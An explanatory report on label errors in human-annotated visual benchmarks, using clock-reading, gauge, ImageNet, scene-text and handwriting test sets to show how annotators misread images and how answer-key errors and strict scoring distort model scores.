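# Label errors in human-annotated visual benchmarks: how annotators misread images and what that does to model scores

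## What a label error in a visual benchmark is

A visual benchmark is a fixed set of images, questions and answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Most of the answers come from people who looked at each image and wrote down what they saw. A label error is a recorded answer that the image contradicts. One example is a photograph of a clock at 10:31 with the recorded answer 6:51. The benchmark would mark a model wrong for answering 10:31 and right for repeating the annotator's mistake.

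An annotator is a person who records an answer, and the recorded answers together form the answer key, or "ground truth", a term that implies they are accurate. For a long time, researchers knew that training sets contained label errors but often treated the labels in test sets as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets and called this assumption a fallacy.

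### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Benchmark builders usually start from pictures that someone else collected. In *It's About Time*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) wanted to test whether a program could read analog clocks in ordinary photographs. They took the images with a readable clock from COCO and OpenImages, two large public collections of everyday scenes, and labeled each one with the hour and minute themselves. That gave them 1,911 test images from COCO and about 1,300 from OpenImages. A third set came from *The Clock* (2010), a 24-hour montage of film scenes with clocks in them, cut so that the time on screen matches the time of day. The researchers could take these labels from the film's running time, without reading a dial.

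A newer clock test, TickTockVQA, had a stricter procedure. In *It's Time to Get It Right*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,483 photographs and set aside 5,247 of them for testing. At least two of the researchers independently labelled each image, and they settled disagreements by consensus, a step usually called adjudication. They added AM or PM when the scene made it clear, and left the field blank when the light could have been from either 6 in the morning or 6 in the evening.

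A program gives the model each image with its question, compares the reply with the answer key and counts the matches. The share of matches is the model's measured accuracy. People want to know its true accuracy, the share of replies that match what the images show, but errors in the key can make the two figures differ. For numerical readings, researchers also set a tolerance, a margin within which a reply still counts as correct. For clock times, Yang and colleagues allowed one minute either way, which they thought close to the limit of what a person can read off a dial without a second hand. Choi and colleagues allowed two. If the key gives 10:31 and a model answers 10:33, the model is wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

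### Five ways to lose a point on one clock

A photograph in Yang and colleagues' collection shows a clock at 10:31 with hands of similar length. Their model mixed up the hour and minute hands and answered 6:51. The first row of the table below shows this case. The other rows are invented variations on the same photograph, and in each the scoring program marks the model's answer wrong.

| Where the fault lies | What the photograph shows | Key | Model's answer |
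|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | A clock at 10:31 | 10:31 | 6:51 |
| The key is wrong | A clock at 10:31 | 6:51 | 10:31 |
| The key is incomplete | Two clocks, one at 10:31 and one at 4:31 | 10:31 | 4:31 |
| The image is ambiguous | Two hands of equal length, one near 12 and one near 1 | 12:05 | 1:00 |
| The scoring rule is too strict | A clock at 10:31 | 10:31 | 29 minutes to eleven |

The first two rows look alike on a score sheet because in both, one party has 10:31 and the other has 6:51. A reader needs the photograph to tell them apart. An hour hand moves half a degree a minute and a minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, so at 10:31 the minute hand stands 186 degrees clockwise from the top, just past the 6. If that hand were the hour hand and the time were 6:51, it would stand at 205.5 degrees, most of the way to the 7. It is almost 20 degrees short of that, so 6:51 is impossible,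 no matter who gave that reading. Yang and colleagues use the same check, looking at where the hour hand sits relative to the hour mark.

An incomplete label differs from a wrong one because the annotator's answer is true. For example, a photograph shows two clocks, the question asks for "the time", and the answer key allows only one reading. Such cases are rare with clocks but common with objects. ImageNet, for many years the standard test of object recognition, gives each photograph exactly one label from a list of 1,000 categories. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined its 50,000 validation images and recorded every object from the list that a viewer notices at once. One image is correctly labeled "barbershop" but also shows a television, a vase, a wall clock and a digital clock. A model that answers "wall clock" is correct but loses the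 point. Another image is labeled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so its label is wrong rather than incomplete.

Volkov and colleagues estimated that about 12% of labels were incorrect, and found that a third of the images (33.3%) had more than one valid label. The second figure comes mostly from the rule of one label per image, under which the label kept was typically the search term that had retrieved the photograph. An audit that reported the two figures as a single "error rate" would blame annotators for a decision made by the benchmark's designers.

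When an image is ambiguous, no better label exists. Suppose a small photograph shows a clock whose hands are equally long. At 1:00, one hand points at the 12 and the other at the 1. At 12:05, the clock looks the same except that the hand near the 12 is 2.5 degrees past it. A careful reader could tell these times apart in a sharp image but not in a blurred one. The benchmark's maintainers can drop the item, accept both answers, or leave out the doubtful part, as Choi and colleagues did with AM and PM. Yang and colleagues partly allowed for ambiguous hands by also reporting how often the correct time was among their model's top two or three guesses.

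Benchmark papers draw these distinctions differently. *JAMMEval* (Sugiura, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which reworked seven Japanese benchmarks for vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and answer in text), uses "ambiguity" for any question without a single definite answer, including matters of taste. Such a question can be about a perfectly sharp photograph, so this category overlaps with what the clock example treats as an incomplete key. *DatBench* (2026), a filtered collection of existing tests, discarded up to 42% of the items in one benchmark about driving scenes, after filtering for images whose resolution was too low as well as for inaccurate and ambiguous labels. Because that figure combines these problems, it measures how much of the benchmark was unusable rather than how often annotators misread a picture.

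In the last row of the table, the annotator and the model both read the clock correctly, but the program compared their answers as strings of characters and found them different. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a repaired version of a test on long documents, says the original test's scoring rule "measures string identity, not correctness". The same problem affects picture questions with answers of a word or two. According to *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026), the counted errors can include both real failures and acceptable answers that are not in the benchmark's preferred form.

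One answer key can contain both kinds of fault. *Enhancing Scientific Visual Question Answering through Multimodal Reasoning and Ensemble Modeling* (2025) gives examples from a set of questions about scientific figures. Some numbers in the key are written as words and others as digits, so a model that answers "3" may be marked wrong only because the key has "three". Another entry is "52,3%" where the figure appears to show 3%, and changing the scoring rule would not fix that error.

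Benchmarks often use a second AI model to judge whether a reply means the same thing as the answer key, even if the wording differs. This helps, but the judge also makes errors. The judge that Sugiura and colleagues used received the question, the key and the reply, but not the image, so it sometimes rejected replies that fitted the image but were worded differently from the key. On the original version of Heron-Bench, one of their seven benchmarks, most of the errors counted against Google's Gemini 3 Pro were the judge's. Most of these came from vague questions, for which the key contained only one of many acceptable replies. The same item can have both an incomplete key and an overly strict scorer, and a person has to look at the image to tell how much each contributed.

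### Why clocks and signs make good test cases

A clock shows one time and a street sign has one word on it, so a second person can normally tell whether a label is correct by checking it against the image. This makes clocks and street signs unusually convenient for studying annotators' errors.

Object labels are much harder to check. The annotators working with Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a television seen in a mirror counts as a television before they could judge a label. They repeatedly revised the category definitions as they worked. At first they tried to label every object in each picture, but they gave this up because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. They could not make some distinctions themselves. The sidewinder and the Saharan horned viper, two desert snakes in the category list, look nearly identical to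 non-experts, and the team confirmed which one a photograph showed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. When an annotator and a reviewer disagree about a picture like that, the cause may be the category definition, a gap in the annotator's knowledge or a misreading of the image.

Clock faces avoid most of these problems. Annotators don't have to choose from a list of categories, and nearly every adult knows how to read a clock. Yang and colleagues compare the task to reading text in photographs, because in both cases a designer chose the shapes so that people could read them. The two hands of a clock also carry overlapping information. The hour hand's position between two numerals shows roughly where the minute hand should be, so a wrong label often contradicts both hands. Yang and colleagues treat the clock as a rather difficult example of an analog scale, a group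 that also includes the dials on scientific instruments and industrial gauges.

The check has limits. Glare or a steep camera angle can hide a hand, and a dial without minute marks can be read only to within a minute or two, so scorers need a tolerance. But these doubts are small, and if the answer key gives 6:51 when the clock shows 10:31, somebody misread the dial or mistyped the answer.

### Annotators and human baselines

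Readers of benchmark papers easily confuse annotators, who write the answer key, with the people who take the finished test as a model would. The test's designers report the second group's score, called the human baseline, for comparison with model scores.

ClockBench, a test of analog clock reading that Alek Safar launched in September 2025, includes a human baseline. Safar gave 180 clock faces to eleven models and five people. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that the people read 89.1% of the faces correctly and the best model 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for the best model. On the current leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the human figure is 90.7%.

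The ClockBench designers scored the five people against a key those people did not write, so their errors do not mean that about a tenth of the key is wrong. A baseline participant who misreads a clock lowers the human score slightly and leaves the models' scores unchanged. But if an annotator misreads a clock and nobody notices, the key contains a wrong answer, and every model or baseline participant that then reads the clock correctly loses a point.

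For that reason, a human baseline is only indirect evidence about annotators. It does suggest that people misread analog dials in tests often enough to be a concern, and annotators read dials too. But some of the tenth of items that participants missed could reflect errors in the answer key. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the full set of clocks is private to keep it out of future models' training data, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports. Annotators also often work under better conditions than test-takers. For TickTockVQA, every image had a second reader, and annotators could discuss their disagreements.

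### Why errors in the key matter more as models improve

The same label errors can account for a larger share of an accurate model's counted misses than of a weaker model's. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 wrong answers in the key amount to a label error rate of 5%. A model that misses 30% of the items has 300 counted misses, and the wrong answers in the key can be responsible for at most 50 of them, or one in six. The real number is probably lower, because a model this weak would have got some of those 50 items wrong anyway. A model that misses 6% has 60 counted misses, and if it reads the mislabelled images correctly, 50 of the 60 are the annotators' mistakes.

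According to Illingworth, the best model on ClockBench in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, still read only 66.7% of the faces correctly. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, those errors could explain at most 15% of the model's misses. Elsewhere, tests that their designers meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 90% on every task in the collection that Sugiura and colleagues had cleaned. The judge caused a significant part of the remaining errors, so Sugiura and colleagues doubted that the collection could still tell stronger models apart.

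*MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, which corrected 106 entries in an existing test, describes errors in the answer key as "invisible to a weak system" and most damaging to the score of a strong one. Such errors also limit how high a model can score. When scores level off near the top of a leaderboard, the scores alone don't show whether the models have stopped improving or have reached that limit.

Someone has to check each miss by eye to tell whether the model or the label is wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) checked the misses of a few of the best ImageNet models of the day, which scored above 97% on a version of the test that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes. Another 40% were obvious errors to a human reviewer. The researchers collected 68 of the worst into a test on which a good model should be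 close to perfect, but the best models were not.

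## How people misread clocks, gauges and other scales

To read a clock, a person has to tell the hands apart, judge where each one points and convert the two positions into a time. Misjudging a position may put the reading off by a minute or two, while confusing the hands can put it off by several hours. But the hands are geared together, so many wrong readings imply hand positions that can't occur together.

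The speeds of the two hands, half a degree and 6 degrees a minute, fix both positions at every moment. At h hours and m minutes, measuring clockwise from the 12 and counting 12 o'clock as h = 0, the hands stand at:

- hour hand: 30h + m/2 degrees
- minute hand: 6m degrees

In principle, the hour hand alone is enough to tell the time. At 10:31 it is 315.5 degrees clockwise from 12, a position it reaches only once in 12 hours. But it moves half a degree per minute, which nobody can judge in an ordinary photograph, so people read the hour from the short hand and the minutes from the long one. The hour hand's position between two numerals is then a rough check, and an annotator who skips it can write down a time that doesn't match the hour hand.

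### Swapped hands

A person who mixes up the hands at 10:31 takes the one at 186 degrees, just past the 6, for the hour hand. Read as a minute hand, the other gives 315.5 ÷ 6 = 52.6 minutes, so the person reads the time as about 6:52. Yang and colleagues' model answered 6:51 for a clock like this. For either answer, the hand near the 6 is about 20 degrees short of where the hour hand would be. That is two thirds of the gap between numerals, which is easy to see if someone looks for it.

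Choi and colleagues used the same calculation to generate wrong answers for training models to prefer the correct time over the swapped one. The swapped hour is the minute hand's angle divided by 30 and rounded down, and the swapped minute is the hour hand's angle divided by 6. At 3:30 the hour hand is at 105 degrees and the minute hand is at 180, which gives 6:18 after rounding. They call the swapped times geometrically consistent, but this is only loosely true, because at 6:18 the hour hand should be 9 degrees past the 6, and the hand in the picture points straight at it.

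When an annotator mistakes the hour hand for the minute hand, the wrong reading fits the hands' positions better at some times than at others. At 10:29:22, the hour hand is at 314.7 degrees and the minute hand is at 176.2 degrees. At 5:52:27, these positions are reversed. If the hands are identical, no reader can tell which of the two times is right, even from a sharp photograph.

Swapping a clock's hour and minute hands gives a different valid time at 132 moments in every 12 hours. Suppose a fraction x of the 12 hours has passed. The hour hand has made x of a turn, and the minute hand has made 12x turns. After a swap, the hour hand is in the 12x position, so the minute hand should have made 12 × 12x = 144x turns. The swapped reading is a real time only if 144x turns end at the same place as x turns, so 144x − x = 143x has to be a whole number. This happens 143 times in 12 hours, or about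 once every five minutes. In 11 of those cases, such as 12:00 and just after 1:05, the hands overlap and swapping them changes nothing. The other 132 moments form 66 pairs, such as 10:29 and 5:52.

If a reader can place the hour hand only to within 3 degrees, swapping the hour and minute hands also gives a plausible time for half a minute before and after each moment when the swap is exact. These intervals add up to nearly a fifth of the day.

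All of this assumes that the hands look alike. On most clocks the hour hand is shorter and thicker, so swapping the two is an avoidable mistake. Perspective makes a swap more likely. On a tower clock seen from the street, a hand that points straight up looks shorter than a hand of the same length that points sideways. Choi and colleagues also mention poor-quality images and clocks whose hands are almost the same length as cases that are difficult even for people.

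### The wrong hour

At 10:57 the hour hand is at 328.5 degrees, 1.5 degrees short of the 11. A person who sees the short hand at the 11 and the long hand three marks before the 12 may write 11:57, which is an hour off even though they saw both hands correctly. At 11:57 the hour hand would be next to the 12, 30 degrees from where it is, so comparing its position with the written time easily catches the error.

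The mistake is most likely just before the hour, when the hour hand has almost reached the next number. At 11:03 the hour hand is 1.5 degrees past the 11 and appears to point at it, but 11 is the correct hour. Annotators who make this error will therefore tend to record times an hour too late rather than too early.

For hands between marks, Choi and colleagues told their models to take the lower hour and the nearest minute. At 10:57 that rule helps only a reader who notices that the hour hand has not quite reached the 11. Starting from the minute hand is safer, because if it is approaching the 12, the hour hand has not yet reached the numeral it seems to touch. On a real clock, the hour hand may also be fitted slightly out of line, and an error of 2 degrees is enough to put it past the 11 at 10:57.

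### Rounding to the nearest five minutes

People often say "twenty-five to eleven" when the clock shows 10:33. An annotator who writes 10:35 is off by two minutes, and the hour hand doesn't help reveal the error because it moves only one degree in that time.

Rounding to the nearest five minutes changes a clock reading by at most two minutes. Choi and colleagues' two-minute tolerance allows for this, but Yang and colleagues' one-minute tolerance does not when the true minute ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8, as four in ten do. Neither tolerance helps when rounding changes the hour, because both groups score the hour separately from the minutes. If a clock showing 10:58 is labeled 11:00, a model that answers 10:58 is marked wrong on the hour.

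It is hard to tell from finished labels how often annotators rounded, because a label of 3:15 could come from a clock showing 3:15 or from one showing 3:14 that the annotator rounded. In TickTockVQA, the photograph collection that Choi and colleagues labelled, the minutes 0, 10, 15, 30 and 45 occur more often than others. Rounding would produce some of this, but so would the times the clocks actually showed. Advertisers usually set watches to 10:10, and hour 10 accounts for 1,759 of the 12,483 labels, against an average of 1,040 per hour, even though Choi and colleagues threw out many of the 10:10 images. They acknowledge that annotators might disagree over 3:14 and 3:15, and give this as a reason for their rule about hands between marks.

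### Mirrored dials, missing numerals and extra hands

Some misreadings pass the hour-hand check. In a mirror-image photograph, a hand at angle a appears at 360 − a, so a clock at 10:31 has its hands at 44.5 and 174 degrees, the correct positions for 1:29. The mirrored reading is always a valid time, equal to 12 hours minus the true time. Only reversed numerals or other reversed writing in the picture can alert the annotator. Such photographs are rare in TickTockVQA, which has 18 flipped images. Clocks built to run backwards pose the same problem, and Yang and colleagues list them among the designs their model failed to read.

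Dials without numerals are much more common. Choi and colleagues counted 2,928 of them, nearly a quarter of their images. A reader has to guess where the 12 is, which is harder for a watch on a bent wrist than for a clock on a wall. Suppose a watch shows 10:31 but the photograph has it turned clockwise by 30 degrees, the width of one hour. The hands now stand at 345.5 and 216 degrees, and a reader who assumes that the 12 is at the top gets 11:36, which is 65 minutes off. At 11:36 the hour hand should be at 348 degrees, and most people wouldn't notice a difference of 2.5 degrees.

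Real clocks can also have second hands, alarm hands, shadows beside a hand, and tails that stick out on the far side of the centre. Yang and colleagues included all of these when they wrote a program to draw artificial clocks for training. Each can mislead a person as well. Someone who mistakes the minute hand's tail for its tip is off by 30 minutes and reads 10:31 as 10:01. The hour hand rules out 10:01 because it is halfway between the 10 and the 11.

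### How well people read the clocks in ClockBench

ClockBench gives some direct evidence of how often people misread clocks. According to The Decoder, its creator Alek Safar drew 36 face designs and made five clocks of each. The designs include Roman and Arabic numerals, mirrored layouts, unusual orientations and coloured backgrounds. Each of the 180 clocks comes with four questions, which cover reading the time, adding or subtracting time, turning a hand by a given angle and converting between time zones. Safar set a margin of error for each clock, with a wider margin for a dial with only an hour hand than for one with three hands.

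Five people took the test in 2025. Their median error was three minutes, but their mean error was 47 minutes, according to Safar's table of errors, which The Decoder reprinted. If half of the errors were three minutes or less, the other half must have averaged at least 91 minutes. Errors that large cannot come from rounding. Swapped hands, a wrong hour or a mirrored face would all explain them, though the published figures do not show which of these mistakes people made.

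The 2025 participants got about a tenth of the clocks wrong, probably more than they would have with ordinary ones. Safar designed many of the faces to be difficult, and 37 of the 180 show impossible times. ClockBench also requires the person or model to decide whether the clock shows a valid time, and then to report the hour, the minute and whatever else is on the face, which can include the seconds, date, month and day of the week. Someone who reads both hands correctly could still miss the item by getting the date wrong.

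Safar has since re-run and expanded the test, according to Illingworth, but the human score has hardly changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives it as 90.1% in the text and 90.7% in the chart. Model scores have risen much faster. The best score in an older version of ClockBench's table is 39.4%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct. By March 2026 the AI Index listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High at 50.6%, compared with the 66.7% that Illingworth found in September.

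The 2025 human average came from only five readers, so one careless participant could have moved it by several points. Even a precise average would describe test-takers rather than annotators.

### What pilots got wrong

Psychologists studied the same kinds of mistake in the 1940s, when pilots had to read altimeters with several pointers on one dial. The dial was numbered from 0 to 9. The long pointer went round once every 1,000 feet, and a shorter one went round once every 10,000 feet. At 4,950 feet, the short pointer is 1.8 degrees from the 5 and the long one is just before the top, so a pilot in a hurry reads 5,950. Reading 10:57 as 11:57 on a clock is the same mistake. A pilot who believes the plane is 1,000 feet higher than it is may fly into the ground.

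In *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display, I*, a study for the US Air Force, Fitts and Jones (1947) used recorded interviews and written reports to collect 270 detailed accounts of errors that pilots had made in reading and interpreting instruments. Reversal errors, in which the pilot interpreted an indication backwards, made up 17% of the accounts. Legibility errors, in which the pilot had trouble seeing the dial properly, made up 14%, and misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13%.

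These are shares of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to describe. They do not show how often pilots misread altimeters, because nobody counted the correct readings. Frightening mistakes are also easier to remember than trivial ones, and the collection excludes pilots whose errors killed them. It is still useful for showing the kinds of errors people make, most of which were not simply failures to see.

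Walter Grether, a psychologist who also worked for the Air Force, drew the same conclusion from a wider survey. Grether (1948), in *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading*, found that making instruments larger or better lit would not remove most of the serious errors, because pilots had to interpret too much between seeing an instrument and acting on it. For the altimeter he recommended a single pointer and a counter showing the number of full turns, which he expected to remove most of the misreadings. His 1949 paper on long-scale indicators, reprinted as Grether (1981), in *Instrument Reading*, found that most instruments that fit a long scale onto a small dial were very hard to read, apart from counters that show the number directly.

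A clock is this kind of instrument, since its dial has 60 marks for 720 minutes. Grether's finding suggests that sharper photographs would help annotators read blurred and tiny clocks but would do little to stop them from confusing the hands or getting the hour wrong. The comparison is imperfect because pilots read their instruments in seconds while flying, whereas an annotator at a desk has time for a second look but may not take it.

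### Gauges, rulers and measuring cylinders

MeasureBench, the largest recent test of reading instruments other than clocks, contains 1,272 photographs of 26 kinds of instrument and 1,170 computer-generated images (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*). The photographs show pressure gauges, thermometers, rulers, water meters and measuring cylinders, as well as clocks. Lin and colleagues call reading such instruments "effortless for humans", but the pilots' accounts do not support this, at least for dials with several pointers.

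To read a gauge, a person first has to work out how much one small division represents. Clocks don't require this step because their scale is always the same. If a measuring cylinder has a numeral every 10 millilitres and four short lines between each pair, the lines make five spaces of 2 millilitres each, so the third line above 60 is 66. A person who counts lines instead of spaces gets 2.5 millilitres per division and reads 67.5. A person who assumes that each line is 1 millilitre reads 63. The cylinder has no second indicator, like a clock's hour hand, that would reveal either mistake.

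The other errors that Lin and colleagues describe come from models, but people reading a scale go through the same steps and can make mistakes at the same points. One error is to place the pointer one mark too far left or right, which turns 4.5 amperes into 4.4. Another is to read the wrong edge of the meniscus, the curved surface of a liquid in a narrow tube. Two errors can also cancel out, as when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the divisions on one cylinder wrongly, made a second mistake and arrived at the correct volume.

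Two careful people may read the same scale a fraction of a division apart, so Lin and colleagues give each image an interval and count any value inside it as correct. The interval is 245 ± 5 millilitres for one measuring cylinder, 64 ± 2 pounds per square inch for a pressure gauge, and 740.1505 ± 0.0001 cubic metres for a water meter. An electricity meter with a digital display has one exact answer. If an instrument has two scales, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit, the answer key has an interval for each. Clocks are treated the same way, and one that doesn't indicate morning or night has two correct answers, 00:30:25 and 12:30:25.

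A range of accepted answers set for each image suits the instrument better than one margin for every image. A two-minute margin is generous for a station clock with a mark for every minute, and may be too strict for a watch without marks. But someone has to choose each range, and it covers only the uncertainty that this person thought of. If the annotator read each line as 1 millilitre when it stood for 2, the range surrounds the wrong value and can exclude the correct answer.

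Rounding is easier to detect on gauges than on clocks. Doctors and nurses who take blood pressure by hand have long tended to record numbers that end in zero, a habit known as end-digit preference. On a scale marked every 2 millimetres of mercury, about one reading in five should end in zero. A much larger share shows that people are rounding, even if nobody knows any patient's true blood pressure.

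Lin and colleagues plotted the readings between 0 and 100 in their answer key and found a fairly smooth spread with no pronounced peaks. Answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, peaked sharply at multiples of ten. If the annotators had rounded to tens as often as the model did, the key would have had peaks there too. The plot is weaker evidence against finer rounding, because the dials have many different scales and rounding to the nearest mark would not produce a peak at any one number.

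### How the builders labelled these test sets

Yang and colleagues read the times in the COCO and OpenImages photographs themselves and thanked one person for help with the labelling. They do not describe a second reading. They took their 1,244 film images from a fan-run website about the montage *The Clock*. The images show scenes from over 600 films, and their times come from the montage's running time.

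Choi and colleagues had at least two independent readings of each photograph but did not report how often the first two differed, which would have shown how hard the images were. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) does report this for clocks drawn by image generators, although its readers were AI systems. Two of them read 1,799 images, each with three clocks, without knowing which time the generator was supposed to draw. The paper gives two agreement rates, 96.0% and 97.3% of dials, so the readers differed on roughly one clock in thirty even with clean artificial dials. A third reader and Cazzaniga settled the disagreements. Agreement does not prove that a reading is right, since both readers can make the same mistake.

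Lin and colleagues recruited ten annotators and gave them instruments that suited their professional backgrounds. One person labelled each photograph, a second verified the label, and a third decided when the two disagreed. Another round of review also covered the intervals and units.

| Test set | Who read the images | Further readings | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, photographs | The researchers | None described | 1 minute either way |
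| Yang and colleagues, film images | Nobody (the film gives the time) | None needed | 1 minute either way |
| Choi and colleagues, TickTockVQA | The researchers | At least one, independent | 2 minutes either way |
| Lin and colleagues, MeasureBench photographs | Ten recruited annotators | A verifier, a third person for disagreements, then a review | Interval chosen for each image |

Checking someone else's reading of a dial is a weaker safeguard than reading it again without seeing the label. If a clock showing 10:57 is labeled "11:57", a checker will find the short hand at the 11 and the long hand just before the 12, as the label led them to expect. Someone who reads the clock without the label at least has a chance to write 10:57.

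All three groups also removed images that were hard to read. Yang and colleagues kept scenes with a readable clock, Choi and colleagues inspected their candidates by hand, and Lin and colleagues dropped blurred, low-resolution and partly hidden instruments. This removes many ambiguous items but does little to stop people from swapping the hands or misreading the hour, which can happen even on a clear dial.

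None of these papers reports what share of its own labels are wrong, and that share can't be worked out from the human scores on ClockBench or the pilots' accounts. The clock collections could be used to measure it. TickTockVQA's test set includes 1,244 film images, exactly as many as Yang and colleagues collected, and Choi and colleagues write that they used the same test sources. If the images are the same, they have two sets of labels, one from the film's timing and one from people who looked at the dials. Wherever the two differ by more than a couple of minutes, someone could check the frame to see whether an annotator misread the clock or the film's makers placed it at the wrong minute.

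## How people misread text, documents and charts

Misread names, codes and numbers are harder to catch than misread words, because a wrong letter in a word usually produces something that isn't a word. If a receipt shows a total of 71.40 and an annotator types 11.40, the wrong total looks as plausible as the right one.

Annotators can also write down a correct reading of a text in more ways than a correct reading of a clock. If two annotators read the same road sign correctly, one may type "STOP" and the other "Stop sign".

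### One character for another

In *SELECT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied labels for scene text, the words in everyday photographs, such as those on street and shop signs. They found that annotators sometimes add a character, leave one out, type a wrong one or swap two neighbouring characters. To train a program to detect these errors, they generated artificial ones, giving wrong characters extra weight because they expected these to be the most common error in real labels. They also made similar-looking characters the most likely replacements, so "i" became "l" more often than it became "n".

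People usually confuse 0 with O, 1 with 7, and capital I with lower-case l. In a word, they can tell which character is meant from the other letters, as with the O in "STOP" on a road sign. In a serial number, they have only the character's shape to go on. Some people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which a reader used to a plain vertical line can mistake for a 7.

One of the standard scene-text test sets labeled a picture of the word OPEN as OPEII because someone mistook the N for two capital I's. *Masked and Permuted Implicit Context Learning for Scene Text Recognition* (2023) corrected the label. The spacing of the letters showed that the two strokes belonged to a single character, and the strokes were the wrong shape for a capital I. The annotator was probably copying shapes, since someone reading for sense would have written OPEN.

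The opposite mistake is to read a familiar word in place of the one printed. People do this when they miss a misprint while proofreading, and text-recognition programs do it too. *Revisiting Scene Text Recognition* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that read the letters YQJ as "you". A related error appears in A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about everyday photographs. One question asks which part of the body Dr. Eng works on, and the answer key gives "heart". *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) points out that the picture contains the word "dentist". The annotator may have seen "Dr." and guessed the rest.

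### Letters at the edge of the picture

Most scene-text tests use small images cropped from photographs, each containing one word. A crop can cut off a letter or include part of a neighbouring word. *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2019) shows a crop of the word "EXIT" with a stray "I" at the end, and one of "G20" with a stray "C". The correct label leaves out the stray letter, but an annotator who sees only the crop has to guess that it belongs to something else.

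When some letters in an image are hidden, annotators must decide whether to write only the visible letters or the whole word. In another of Baek and colleagues' examples, something hides the S in HOUSE, and the answer key has the whole word. A person who typed only the visible letters would have disagreed with the key without misreading anything. Jiang and colleagues made a separate test of incomplete words by cropping the first or last letter from 1,495 easy pictures. Unless a test's designers give annotators a rule, some will complete the word and others won't.

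### How many scene-text labels are wrong

Jiang and colleagues ran 13 recognition programs on the 7,672 pictures in the six usual scene-text test sets. For 298 pictures, none of the programs gave an answer that matched the label. About 76 of these (25.5%) had wrong labels. Another 35.2% were practically unreadable, since five people had three guesses each and all fifteen guesses were wrong. The wrong labels make up about 1% of the whole collection. That is a minimum, because Jiang and colleagues did not look for wrong labels among pictures where at least one program's answer matched the label.

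Four years earlier, Baek and colleagues had checked every label in a similar collection of 8,539 pictures. They reported three error rates for the same labels:

- 1.3% if only letters and digits have to be right
- 6.1% if punctuation and other special characters have to be right as well
- 24.1% if capitals have to be right

The third figure comes almost entirely from how annotators recorded the words, not from misreading. In IIIT, the largest of the six sets that Jiang and colleagues used, annotators typed every word in capitals, regardless of how it appeared in the picture. A program that correctly answered "Hotel" was therefore marked wrong when capitalization counted, because the label was "HOTEL". The 13 programs averaged 50.3% on IIIT when capitalization counted and 85.89% when it didn't.

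Researchers usually avoid mismatches in capitals and punctuation by converting both the label and the program's answer to lower case and deleting the punctuation. That is fair to the programs, but the test then doesn't measure whether they can read capitals or punctuation. For *UnrealText* (2020), researchers paid crowd workers to relabel 6,837 pictures from four of the sets with capitals and punctuation included. Converting to lower case also doesn't fix every mix-up. If an annotator types a lower-case "l" for a capital "I", the label is still wrong, because the capital becomes "i".

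Accents cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues, like many others, used an alphabet of 36 characters, a to z and 0 to 9, which has no accented letters. In French, *marché* means a market and *marche* means a step or a walk, so an annotator who drops the accent has written a different word, and scoring with those 36 characters can't distinguish the two.

Liu and colleagues have the newest estimate of label errors in scene text, but it covers training labels. Their program removed about 8.7% of 273,000 labelled pictures, drawn from 11 collections of real photographs, as probable errors. Three recognition programs trained on the rest improved by 0.35, 0.65 and 1.00 points. Removing pictures at random did not generally help, so the gains depended on which pictures the program removed. The 8.7% probably includes some correct labels for difficult pictures.

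### Handwriting

Arabic script is hard to transcribe because many letters differ only in their dots. *Ba*, *ta* and *tha* share the same body, but *ba* has one dot below it, *ta* has two above and *tha* has three above. Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues point out in *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (2026) that readers easily miss such small marks in damaged scans. Vowel marks are optional, so two careful people can transcribe the same line differently and both be right.

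Al-azzawi and colleagues audited six collections of lines of handwritten text. They trained a recognition program on each collection and had people check the lines where its output differed most from the label. The table gives the results for the test portions.

| Collection | Language | Faulty lines in the test set | Share of test lines | Lines with misread text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muharaf | Arabic | 126 | 9.4% | 9 |
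| Ajami | Hausa and Fulfulde | 86 | 9.2% | 20 |
| PHTI | Pashto | 72 | 1.3% | 48 |
| NUST-UHWR | Urdu | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |
| KHATT | Arabic | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| PHTD | Persian | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Only nine of the 126 faulty lines in Muharaf had a wrong transcription. Those nine lines are 0.7% of the test set. Seventy were in another script, such as Latin letters or numerals, and the rest were stamps, signatures, badly cut lines and lines that were upside down or sideways. Al-azzawi and colleagues count these as errors because the test is about reading Arabic script, but they acknowledge that someone studying archives might want to keep them. The audit probably missed small slips. One missing dot in a line of a hundred characters changes that line's error rate by one percentage point, which would put it far down the list that reviewers worked from.

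Removing the faulty lines from the test sets, without retraining the program, reduced its share of wrong characters from 10.11% to 8.47% on Muharaf and from 8.22% to 7.42% on PHTI.

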